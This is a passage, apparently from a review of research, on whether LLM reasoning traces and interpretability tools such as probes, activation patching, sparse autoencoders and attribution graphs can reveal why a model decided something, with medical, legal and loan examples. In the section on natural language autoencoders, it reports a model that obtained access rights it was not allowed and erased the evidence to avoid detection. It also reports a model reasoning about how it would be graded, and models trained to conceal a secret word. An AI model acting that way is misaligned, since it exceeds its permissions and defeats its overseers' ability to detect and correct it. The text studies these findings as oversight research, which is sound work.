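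They also counted how often a model named the authority again after committing to a verdict. On SCOTUS, the rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The largest model changed its SCOTUS verdicts more often than any other when the authority changed, yet it named the authority again in only 10% of its traces. A reader therefore cannot tell how much a verdict depends on an article by counting how often the trace mentions it. The lens does not show this either, because it shows which verdict the activations favor but not what led to it.

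### Removing evidence from medical cases

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and had to support each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again.

In one question, a six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light-colored skin and silver hair, and his white blood cells contain large vacuoles with microbes inside. The answer options include Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. One model's trace had a step for each of the three findings. If hiding the finding about the blood cells changed the model's answer and hiding the others did not, one of the three steps would count as causal.

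Afolabi and colleagues averaged this proportion over all $N$ questions to get what they call causal density:

$$\text{causal density}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{T_i}$$

$T_i$ is the number of steps for question $i$, and $c_i$ is the number of those steps whose removal changed the answer. The result was 10% for ChatGPT-5, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude.

The other 90% of steps may still affect the answer. Suppose any two of the boy's three findings are enough for a diagnosis. Hiding one finding at a time never changes the answer, so the causal density is zero, even though hiding all three would leave the model with no basis for the diagnosis. The actual question also repeats information. When the researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the boy's bacterial infections still appeared in the next sentence as the reason for his several hospital stays. A model that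 relied entirely on the infections could therefore have given the same answer.

Afolabi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound for this reason. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a review of tests of clinical reasoning, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) agree that hiding one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. Chance could also have made the figure too high. The models ran at their default settings, and Afolabi and colleagues do not describe rerunning the unedited questions to see how many answers would have changed anyway.

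An experiment on film reviews suggests that redundancy strongly affects how often deleting part of a reasoning trace changes the answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the trace. This changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time when a review contained a single clue, and 35% of the time when the clues conflicted, as in a review that praised the story and criticized the acting. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 8% to 28%. Exam questions often contain several clues that point to the same diagnosis, so a low rate may be due more to the question than to the trace. The rate also varied by model on medical exam questions, from less than 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for Grok-4's reasoning mode.

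In Afolabi and colleagues' results, removing reasoning steps harmed more predictions than it improved for all three models. They report the opposite, and take it as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. ChatGPT-5 originally got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. On average, a removal repaired 31% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of the right ones, but that amounts to about 2.5 questions repaired and 4.6 spoiled.

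### Traces that miss a change in the case

In a larger study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined both the reasoning traces and the answers of 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They edited the questions in ways that might matter to a doctor, for example by changing "mild" to "severe", adding a negation, or altering the patient's age or sex. For 72.9% of these edits, the trace did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same.

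In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about preventing acute mountain sickness and an edited version about chronic mountain sickness. It recommended the same drug both times, and its second trace still discussed the acute form. That trace is clearly defective because it explains an answer to the original question instead of the edited one.

Many of the other cases may be harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. The trace can also reasonably omit the change if, for example, the edit changes the patient's sex and the choice of drug does not depend on it. The 72.9% figure therefore includes both careless reading and sensible omissions.

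Xu and colleagues have stronger evidence that these traces contributed little to the models' answers. Accuracy did not fall when the models answered without a trace or with a corrupted one. However, the open-weight models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the questions were multiple-choice. The results may not hold for a larger model analyzing a long patient record.

### The case for using traces anyway

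A clinician or lawyer can check whether the reasons in a trace are sound, whether or not those reasons produced the answer. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data but explains it with textbook knowledge. The explanation is unfaithful, but the doctor can still check it against the facts about the patient. Where the law requires a justification, as with the FDA's test for software that advises clinicians, an explanation that can be checked in this way may be enough.

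Such checks can also find mistakes even when the final answer is correct. In a study described by Jiang and colleagues, Rao and colleagues scored 21 models separately on each stage of a diagnosis. The models did well at the final diagnosis but poorly at listing the possibilities early on, and they tended to settle on one disease too soon. A hospital that looked only at final diagnoses would have missed this tendency, which could be dangerous with an unusual patient.

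In law, software can do part of the checking. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) used a logic solver, a program that determines whether a conclusion strictly follows from given statements. One contract allowed a recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose it was disclosed for. It does not follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the contract, because the contract might not state that purpose. When five models judged such conclusions directly, between 12% and 30% of all their answers accepted a conclusion that did not strictly follow. A lawyer who knows to look for the missing assumption can catch this mistake without knowing what happened inside the model.

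Checking reasons on their merits does not show whether the model followed the procedure it describes. Wang and colleagues also asked the models to translate contracts into formal logic and use the solver to classify the conclusions. All five models sometimes presented a conclusion as formally derived when the solver's output did not support it, which could be discovered only by running the solver.

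A patient who receives a trace probably can't check it the way a doctor can. In another part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the three models, whereas the laypeople rated them about equally.

Another argument for traces is that a model may need the written steps to solve a hard problem, in which case they are part of how it reaches the answer. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical model on 217 pairs of similar maternal and child-health cases with different correct diagnoses. The model got both cases right in 53.5% of pairs when it answered directly and in 63.6% when it reasoned first and received extra space to finish its answer. Its traces also often indicated what it would answer. Of the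 94 traces that ended without a usable answer, 75 stated a diagnosis, and the model's eventual answer matched that diagnosis in 67 cases.

A gain in accuracy does not prove that the model used the content of its steps. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after researchers added meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, which gives a model more computation but no reasons. Extra computation could also explain some of the benefit of a medical trace. To find out, a hospital would have to alter the steps in traces from its own difficult cases and see whether the model's answers changed.

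A trace is also useful as a warning, as Arcuschin and colleagues concluded from their tests. A doctor who saw only the answer "A" would not know that Llama had confused chronic with acute mountain sickness, but the confusion is obvious in the trace.

A reasoning trace without visible errors offers only weak reassurance. When Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never did. A doctor who knew the right answer could have spotted the mistake, but one relying on the model for it might have found the explanation convincing.

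## Inspecting a model's internal mechanisms

If a reasoning trace can leave out the fact that changed a decision, an investigator might look for that fact in the model's activations. Suppose Dana Miller suspects that the name on the application contributed to the denial. Some methods show only that the activations encode the race associated with the name, while others test whether that information affected the decision.

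### Linear probes

The simplest kind of probe is linear, which means that it relies on a weighted sum of the activations. To build one for race, an analyst would run a few thousand applications through the model, save the activations at one layer, and label each application by whether the name is typically Black or typically White. Training then finds a weight for each number in the activations. For a new application with activations $h$, the probe computes

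$$P(\text{Black name}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. If $w\cdot h+b$ comes to 2, the probability is 88%. If it comes to 0, the probability is 50%.

A simple classifier often works on a model's activations because many concepts correspond to directions in them. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, truth and political beliefs among the examples researchers have found.

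A probe that is accurate on new applications shows that the probed layer contains the information, but later layers may not use it.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular set of activations affects the answer. *Behemoth* (2026), a study of how to make models forget facts, describes the method, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and save its activations.
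2. Run it on an altered prompt that leads to a different answer.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace the activations at one place in the model with the saved ones, and let the model compute the rest.

Suppose the original application has a credit score of 780 and the altered one has 580. The logit for "A" (approve) minus the logit for "B" (deny) is 3 in the original run and −1 in the altered run. The analyst then replaces the activations at the position of the credit score in layer 10, and the difference rises to 2. The restored share is

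$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}}-D_{\text{altered}}}=\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)}=0.75$$

Replacing those activations restored three-quarters of the difference and turned a denial into an approval. The activations therefore carry information that affects the model's decisions on these two applications.

Patching uses activations from a real run, so it avoids the main problem with the mortgage study's steering, which pushed the activations much further than a change of name does. But patching measures a share of the difference between two runs, and changing the name barely moved Gemma's average logit gap in that study. The denominator would therefore be close to zero, and the share would mean little. Patching would be more informative for an individual pair of applications in which the name changed the logits substantially.

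*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the results depend on which prompts the analyst compares, how large a piece of the model they replace, and how they measure the effect. A high share can also be trivial, because at the last position of the prompt, just before the final layer, the answer has already formed, so copying those activations copies the answer.

Patching also doesn't always identify the best place to fix a model. In *Behemoth*, patching identified an early block of the model as important. One method of editing facts worked best on that block, but fine-tuning worked best on the last blocks.

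### Sparse autoencoders

An analyst who uses a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that found no recognizable racial feature in the mortgage study, can suggest candidates without that guidance. It turns a model's activations $h$ into a much longer list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a paper on language models in finance, gives the two quantities that training keeps small. With a weight $\lambda$ to balance them, the objective is

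$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations $\hat{h}$ are from the originals. The second adds up the sizes of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, an encoding with an error of 4 and feature sizes that add up to 10 has a total of 9, while one with an error of 5 and feature sizes that add up to 4 has a total of 7. Training minimizes the total, so it favors the second encoding even though it is less accurate. A sparse autoencoder therefore loses some of the information in the activations to produce a list of features short enough to read.

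Usually a language model labels each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and the label may not fit other kinds of text. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found a feature with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that often responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Another feature, labeled as relating to highway development, responded to "bypass" and other terms related to blood flow. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new labels from clinical text.

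A label may correctly predict when a feature will be active and still be wrong about what the feature does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that testing these predictions cannot distinguish the right label from one for something that tends to occur alongside what the right label describes.

An active feature is evidence that something is present in the activations. An analyst can test whether the model uses it by setting the feature to zero and seeing whether the output changes.

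### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps between a prompt and an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Their procedure was roughly this:

1. Train a substitute for the model's feed-forward steps, built from 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time.
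2. Run the prompt through the substitute, copy the attention patterns from the real model, and add correction terms for everything the substitute fails to reproduce.
3. Compute how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the output.
4. Remove the weak connections and group features with related meanings.
5. Suppress a group of features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

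The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A graph describes the substitute model, so without this kind of experiment it is only a hypothesis about the real one.

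Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model did. Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, a graph could show what happened to information from Miller's name but not why the model attended to that part of the text. A bank could not analyse every application this way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a graph took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words.

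The table ranks the four methods from the weakest evidence that a model uses a piece of information to the strongest.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations and labels for one trait | A prediction of the trait | The information is present |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A short list of active features | Something is present, and its label may be wrong |
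| Attribution graph | One prompt and a trained substitute model | A diagram of possible steps | How the model may use the information, until somebody tests it |
| Activation patching | Two prompts with different answers | The share of the difference restored | Activations at that place affect the answer |

Patching ranks highest because it changes the real model and measures the result. An attribution graph gives equally strong evidence that the model uses a piece of information once researchers have tested the graph in the real model, and it also proposes a route from input to output. But patching doesn't identify the information it moves. If two applications differ only in the applicant's name, the patched activations could carry race, the name's rarity, or some other difference between the names.

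All of these methods require expertise. Huang and colleagues found that most tools for working with a model's internals serve expert auditors and few serve laypeople, so Miller would have to rely on someone else's interpretation.

### Checking a model's account of itself

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as schools teach. The attribution graph showed that the model had instead used two parallel routes. One used a lookup table to find the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The other estimated that the sum was near 92, and combining the two gave 95.

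The researchers also checked the table's role when the model completed the year of a journal citation, which it could calculate by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. The same features were active. Replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 plus 9.

They attribute the false account to differences between how a model learns to add and how it learns to describe addition. It learns the description from text that people wrote, while training shapes the calculation directly. A model could similarly learn to assess loans one way and describe loan assessment the way textbooks do.

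In the second case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It cannot calculate that cosine internally. In the prompt, the user also said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4, as if it had calculated the cosine first. The graph showed that the model had instead taken the 4 from the prompt and divided it by 5 to get 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to give 0.8.

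An investigator could have discovered the hint's influence without the graph, since changing the suggested answer consistently changed the model's answer to match. The graph also showed how the hint influenced the model, which had worked backward from the suggested answer to get a number that it then presented as a step toward that answer. The equivalent in Miller's case would be a model that called the debt too high because it had already decided to deny the loan, rather than one that denied the loan because it judged the debt too high.

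Graphs can also support a model's account. In a medical example, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances and gave suspected preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, although the prompt never used the word. The strongest inputs to these features were pregnancy and blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease, the other diagnosis it had considered.

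For another patient, with worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude recommended asking about chest pain and gave a sensible rationale. This time, the model's internal features for a heart attack and related conditions received only weak input from the listed symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had weighed the possible diagnoses against each other.

The researchers chose these examples partly because the method worked on them, and in the cosine case they already had a good idea of what they would find. The examples are therefore good evidence that a model's account can be wrong, but weak evidence of how often an investigator with no prior suspicion would discover the error.

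### Race in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether sparse autoencoders could find and reduce racial bias in clinical work. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2 and public sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features. Their data were hospital discharge summaries of adults who had reported their race as Black or White. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race.

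Researchers trained a probe to predict race from the features in each patient's note. In both models, the most predictive feature had a label referring to African-American ethnicity. In randomly chosen pairs of notes, one from a Black patient and one from a White patient, this feature was more active in the Black patient's note 63% of the time for the smaller model and 72% for the larger one, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

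The feature responded to the words "Black" and "African American", and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found similar associations in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

To test whether the feature affected outputs, they strengthened it while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays. They asked each model to state the patient's race, judge whether the patient might become belligerent, and give its reasons. The share of patients judged at risk of belligerence rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

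None of the reasons mentioned race. In one example, the unaltered model wrote that the patient's race was not given and answered that there was no risk. After the change, it described the patient as African American and answered that there was a risk, citing stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

However, these figures probably overstate the effect of race. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly. The researchers also chose the strength on a separate set of 100 patients, using a score that rewarded settings with more "yes" answers as long as the text stayed fluent. The small changes for the White feature suggest that choosing the strength this way was not enough to create a large effect by itself. They do not rule out an effect from the suggestion of violence, because the White feature may not respond to violence.

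Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by setting the feature to zero. In an artificial task, the models invented 500 patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of those patients who were Black with no intervention, with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and with the feature set to zero.

| Condition | Model | No intervention | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
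| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction every time. The results were very different on four more realistic tasks. In three, the models read a patient's notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition. In the fourth, they decided whether to give pain medication to patients who all needed it. The researchers wrote each case twice, once with a Black patient and once with a White one, and compared the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" between the two versions. A positive gap means the model leaned more toward "yes" for the Black patient.

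This time they removed every feature that seemed related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The instruction was "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race."

| Task | Model | Cases | Racial gap before | After the instruction | After removing the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 437 | 0.15 | Overcorrected | No change |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 229 | 0.18 | Smaller | Smaller by 0.03 |
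| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 223 | 0.51 | Smaller | Smaller by 0.05 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 100 | 0.17 | Smaller | No change |
| Pain medication | 9B | 100 | −0.20 | Smaller | No change |

If the probability of "yes" would otherwise be 50%, a gap of 0.18 raises it to about 54% and a gap of 0.51 to about 62%. The smaller model was slightly more likely to give pain medication to Black patients, and the larger one slightly less likely.

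One sentence in the prompt therefore had more effect than removing the features, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse. Removing features from five layers at once did not help. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical information. Removing all of those features might also remove medical knowledge.

Internal edits can still reduce bias despite this failure. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, instructions failed to reduce bias in realistic prompts, while an internal edit made without a sparse autoencoder succeeded. The two studies used different tasks and models, so neither instructions nor internal edits are clearly better in general. A hospital would have to compare them on its own cases.

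### Occupational bias

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias in how models represent a user's expertise. They averaged the activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for statements by beginners. This gave an expertise direction $e$. A user's expertise score is how far the activations $h$ at the end of the prompt lie along that direction:

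$$E=\frac{h\cdot e}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on 100 questions about each of 20 professions. Each question ended with a remark about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." For every group, they collected 10,000 answers and measured how hard they were to read, on the theory that a model writes more complex answers for experts.

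The scores were generally sensible, with higher values for adults than for children and for users who worked in the relevant profession. But they also varied with traits that should not matter, such as race. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender.

Fuentes and Mueller then gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that suggested different races and genders. The table shows how subtracting or adding the expertise direction changed the share of candidates that each model would hire.

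| Model | Direction subtracted | Unaltered | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Only Gemma-2-2B responded strongly to both adding and subtracting the direction. In the other two models, subtracting it may have lowered hiring partly by disrupting the model. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so it is doubtful that the score measures how that model judges competence.

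The unaltered models showed no significant difference in hiring rates between the groups, although their internal scores differed. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behavior can miss bias. That is possible, but with only 111 résumés, the study could have missed a hiring gap of a few percentage points. Their steering results, like those of the mortgage study, do not show that the much smaller differences between groups that occur without steering change any decisions.

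### Gender stereotypes

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether step-by-step reasoning removes gender bias or only hides it. Five open-weight models answered questions from four benchmarks about gender stereotypes. Each question offered a stereotypical answer, the opposite answer, and an option such as "Cannot be determined", which was always correct. The table shows how often the models chose the correct option on three of the benchmarks, without and with the instruction to think step by step.

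| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 43% → 76% | 22% → 31% | 32% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% → 95% | 65% → 79% | 60% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% → 97% | 95% → 93% | 82% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.9% → 99.9% | 97% → 93% | 78% → 69% |
| QwQ | 97% → 99% | 85% → 68% | 64% → 64% |

Reasoning mostly helped the two models that did worst without it, but it often hurt the others, including QwQ, which its developer trained specifically to reason.

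Pearman and colleagues also measured how much attention the three Qwen models, including QwQ, paid to the stereotypical and opposite answers. On StereoSet, reasoning made that attention more balanced. They then trained probes, slightly more complex than linear ones, to predict from the activations which type of answer a model would choose. Most probes were accurate at all but the earliest layers, with or without reasoning, and they conclude that reasoning leaves the underlying gender bias in place.

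The probes do not really establish this. They predicted the model's own answer, which is likely to be readable from the activations shortly before the model gives it, so a probe could be just as accurate on an unbiased model. High accuracy can also be misleading when a model nearly always gives the correct answer. Qwen2.5-32B did so on BBQ 99.9% of the time, so a probe that always predicted the correct option would look nearly perfect without having learned anything. Pearman and colleagues recognized this and excluded those probes.

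### Economic forecasts and stated reasons

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's stated reasons with its active features. Gemma-2-9B read *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 and predicted whether each one would raise or lower 14 economic quantities, such as employment and bond rates. The researchers had sorted 7,278 features of a sparse autoencoder into 46 topics, including inflation and risk aversion.

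They estimated each feature's contribution by multiplying how active it was by how sensitive the forecast was to it. If a feature's activation is 2 and small increases in it raise the forecast's score at a rate of 0.3 per unit, its estimated contribution is 0.6. Unlike a list of active features, this method gives a contribution of zero to any active feature that has no influence on the forecast.

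In a separate prompt, the model divided 100 points among the topics it considered relevant to the forecast. The two rankings of topics partly agreed, but for four of the 14 quantities, including the three-month Treasury bill rate, the correlation was not statistically significant. In their summary, Chen and colleagues call this a stark disconnect, but elsewhere they call even the partial agreement remarkable, which fits their results better.

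Some of the disagreement may come from the scan rather than the model's self-report. The contributions are approximations, the topic labels may be imperfect, and the researchers kept only 5.6% of the autoencoder's 131,072 features. If a forecast depended on something outside the 46 topics, the scan would miss it. A credit analyst could use such a comparison to decide which explanations to examine more closely, but not to determine which account is right.

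The researchers also used the features to correct the model's wrong prediction that the Treasury bill rate would rise during the 2008 financial crisis. The model's explanation was that nervous investors would buy the bills, but such buying lowers the rate. When the researchers strengthened a feature for quantitative easing, which central banks use to push rates down, the model predicted a fall and cited the central bank's response. This shows that the feature can influence the forecast. It is weaker evidence that the model's error came from ignoring the central bank, because the researchers already knew the right answer and chose a feature that pointed to it.

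### Translating activations into words

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's activations in ordinary English. One language model turns a set of activations into a short text, and a second reconstructs the activations from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that this goal does not require the text to be true or even readable. Developers therefore start from readable examples and penalize text that drifts away from normal English.

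Anthropic has used the method on frontier models before releasing them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about how someone would grade its work, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access rights it was not supposed to have and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations referred to the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

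Bazzani and Mossing tested how reliable such descriptions of activations are on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They asked it to identify the native language of people who had written English essays, the age group of bloggers, and the period when a book was written. It was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. A model's activations might therefore encode that a loan applicant is not a native speaker of English even if the model cannot report this when asked.

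The method was less useful for finding causes. The researchers showed the model 30 exam questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they checked whether removing the mark changed its answer, and whether the description of its activations revealed the mark's influence. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in a different situation.

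The descriptions also contain many false claims. Rewarding true statements at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to differences between a model and a further-trained version of it. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models that researchers had trained to conceal one. They were less successful at detecting models that had learned harmful behavior, beating a test without internal access but not the best existing methods. A lender that adapts a general model to its own loans could use such a comparison to look for unintended changes.

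*Would this change your answer?* is the most direct test of whether reading activations helps explain behavior. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it whether the change would substantially alter that model's behavior. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B misunderstood some code in 26 of 30 runs. Renaming two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

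Opus made its predictions from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its accuracy, and they did not help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. The tools sometimes revealed something useful and sometimes misled the predicting model. They usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior without connecting the two. For the changes that altered behavior, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

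The study allowed only tools that read activations, so it doesn't show how well patching or other interventions would have worked. The alternative, in which an AI agent proposed 5 to 15 changes to a prompt and measured their effects by rerunning the model, cost only about one to two dollars per full investigation.

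## Whether internal findings can serve as evidence

Suppose an expert tells a court that "feature 4,112", labelled "African-American names", was active when the model denied Dana Miller's loan. The fourth premise holds that findings like this can supply what output-based explanations lack. Those explanations often failed because they named factors that had not affected the decision, fitted several different models equally well, or changed from one run to the next. Internal findings should have to pass the same tests, so the expert would need to show that the feature affected the decision, that no other explanation fits equally well, and that another expert would find the same thing. The court would also have to understand the finding.

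US federal judges ask similar questions about scientific testimony. Under Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), they can consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, and whether specialists accept it.

### Cause

An active feature shows only that some information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, urges care in drawing conclusions from this. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a philosophical paper on whether a model's statements about itself can count as evidence, is stricter. It requires researchers to identify an internal state independently of the statements it is meant to explain, then change that state while keeping the prompt fixed. Miller's expert could find a direction for race using other people's applications, remove it while the model processes Miller's application,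 and see whether the denial becomes an approval.

Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment comes close to meeting this rule because they found their directions in separate, invented scenarios. The steering in the mortgage study is weaker evidence because it pushed the activations much further than changing a name does.

A causal test also needs a comparison with meaningless edits, such as edits to random features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did as well as trained ones on several standard tests, including one that involves editing features to change the output. If editing a random feature reverses Miller's denial as easily as editing feature 4,112, the reversal is not evidence that the feature's label explains the denial.

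### Rival explanations

Researchers often explain a behavior by finding a circuit, a small part of a network that can reproduce the behavior by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues ask whether a behavior has only one such explanation. They borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics, where it means that the evidence allows only one answer.

The main example is a logic function called XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A lender would be using XOR if it flagged an application whenever a payslip and a bank statement disagreed about whether the applicant has a job. A network could compute this flag in at least two ways. It could check whether at least one document shows a job and whether both do, then flag the application if only the first is true. Or it could check whether only the payslip shows a job and whether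 only the bank statement does, then flag the application if either is true.

| Payslip | Statement | At least one | Both | Only payslip | Only statement | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods produce the same outputs, so the outputs cannot show which one the network uses. Looking inside the network might not identify the method either, because one neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when neither document shows a job, 0.5 when one does and 0.9 when both do. An analyst who counts anything above 0.3 as "yes" will conclude that the neuron computes whether at least one document shows a job, while an analyst who uses a cutoff of 0.7 will conclude that it computes whether both do.

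Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and tested every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave perfect answers, with an average of 536 valid readings each. They also tried the reverse, searching for neurons that might carry out two candidate algorithms, and found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. In a perfect match, changing the neurons affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm would. Passing this causal test therefore does not guarantee that an explanation is the only one.

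The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network, from a median of 38 circuit readings with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. Language models might therefore leave less room for rival explanations, because they learn many tasks. They also take far more inputs than XOR's four, and the extra inputs could rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

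In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply from real but small language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, writing "D" after seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different, but in all but the smallest model, the connections that most of them shared were enough to recover at least 99% of their performance. Many of the differences seem to come from which redundant connections the search happened to keep. Even so, Bayat Makou and colleagues warn against treating any single circuit as the mechanism.

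If a court only has to decide whether Miller's name caused the denial, it does not need to choose between rival explanations that all include that cause. It would need to choose if it had to decide why the name mattered, and the reason was race in one explanation and the name's rarity in another.

### Repeating the analysis

Two analysts can also disagree because their methods are noisy. More examples or better methods might reduce this noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) distinguish it from the problem of rival explanations, which would remain even with unlimited data.

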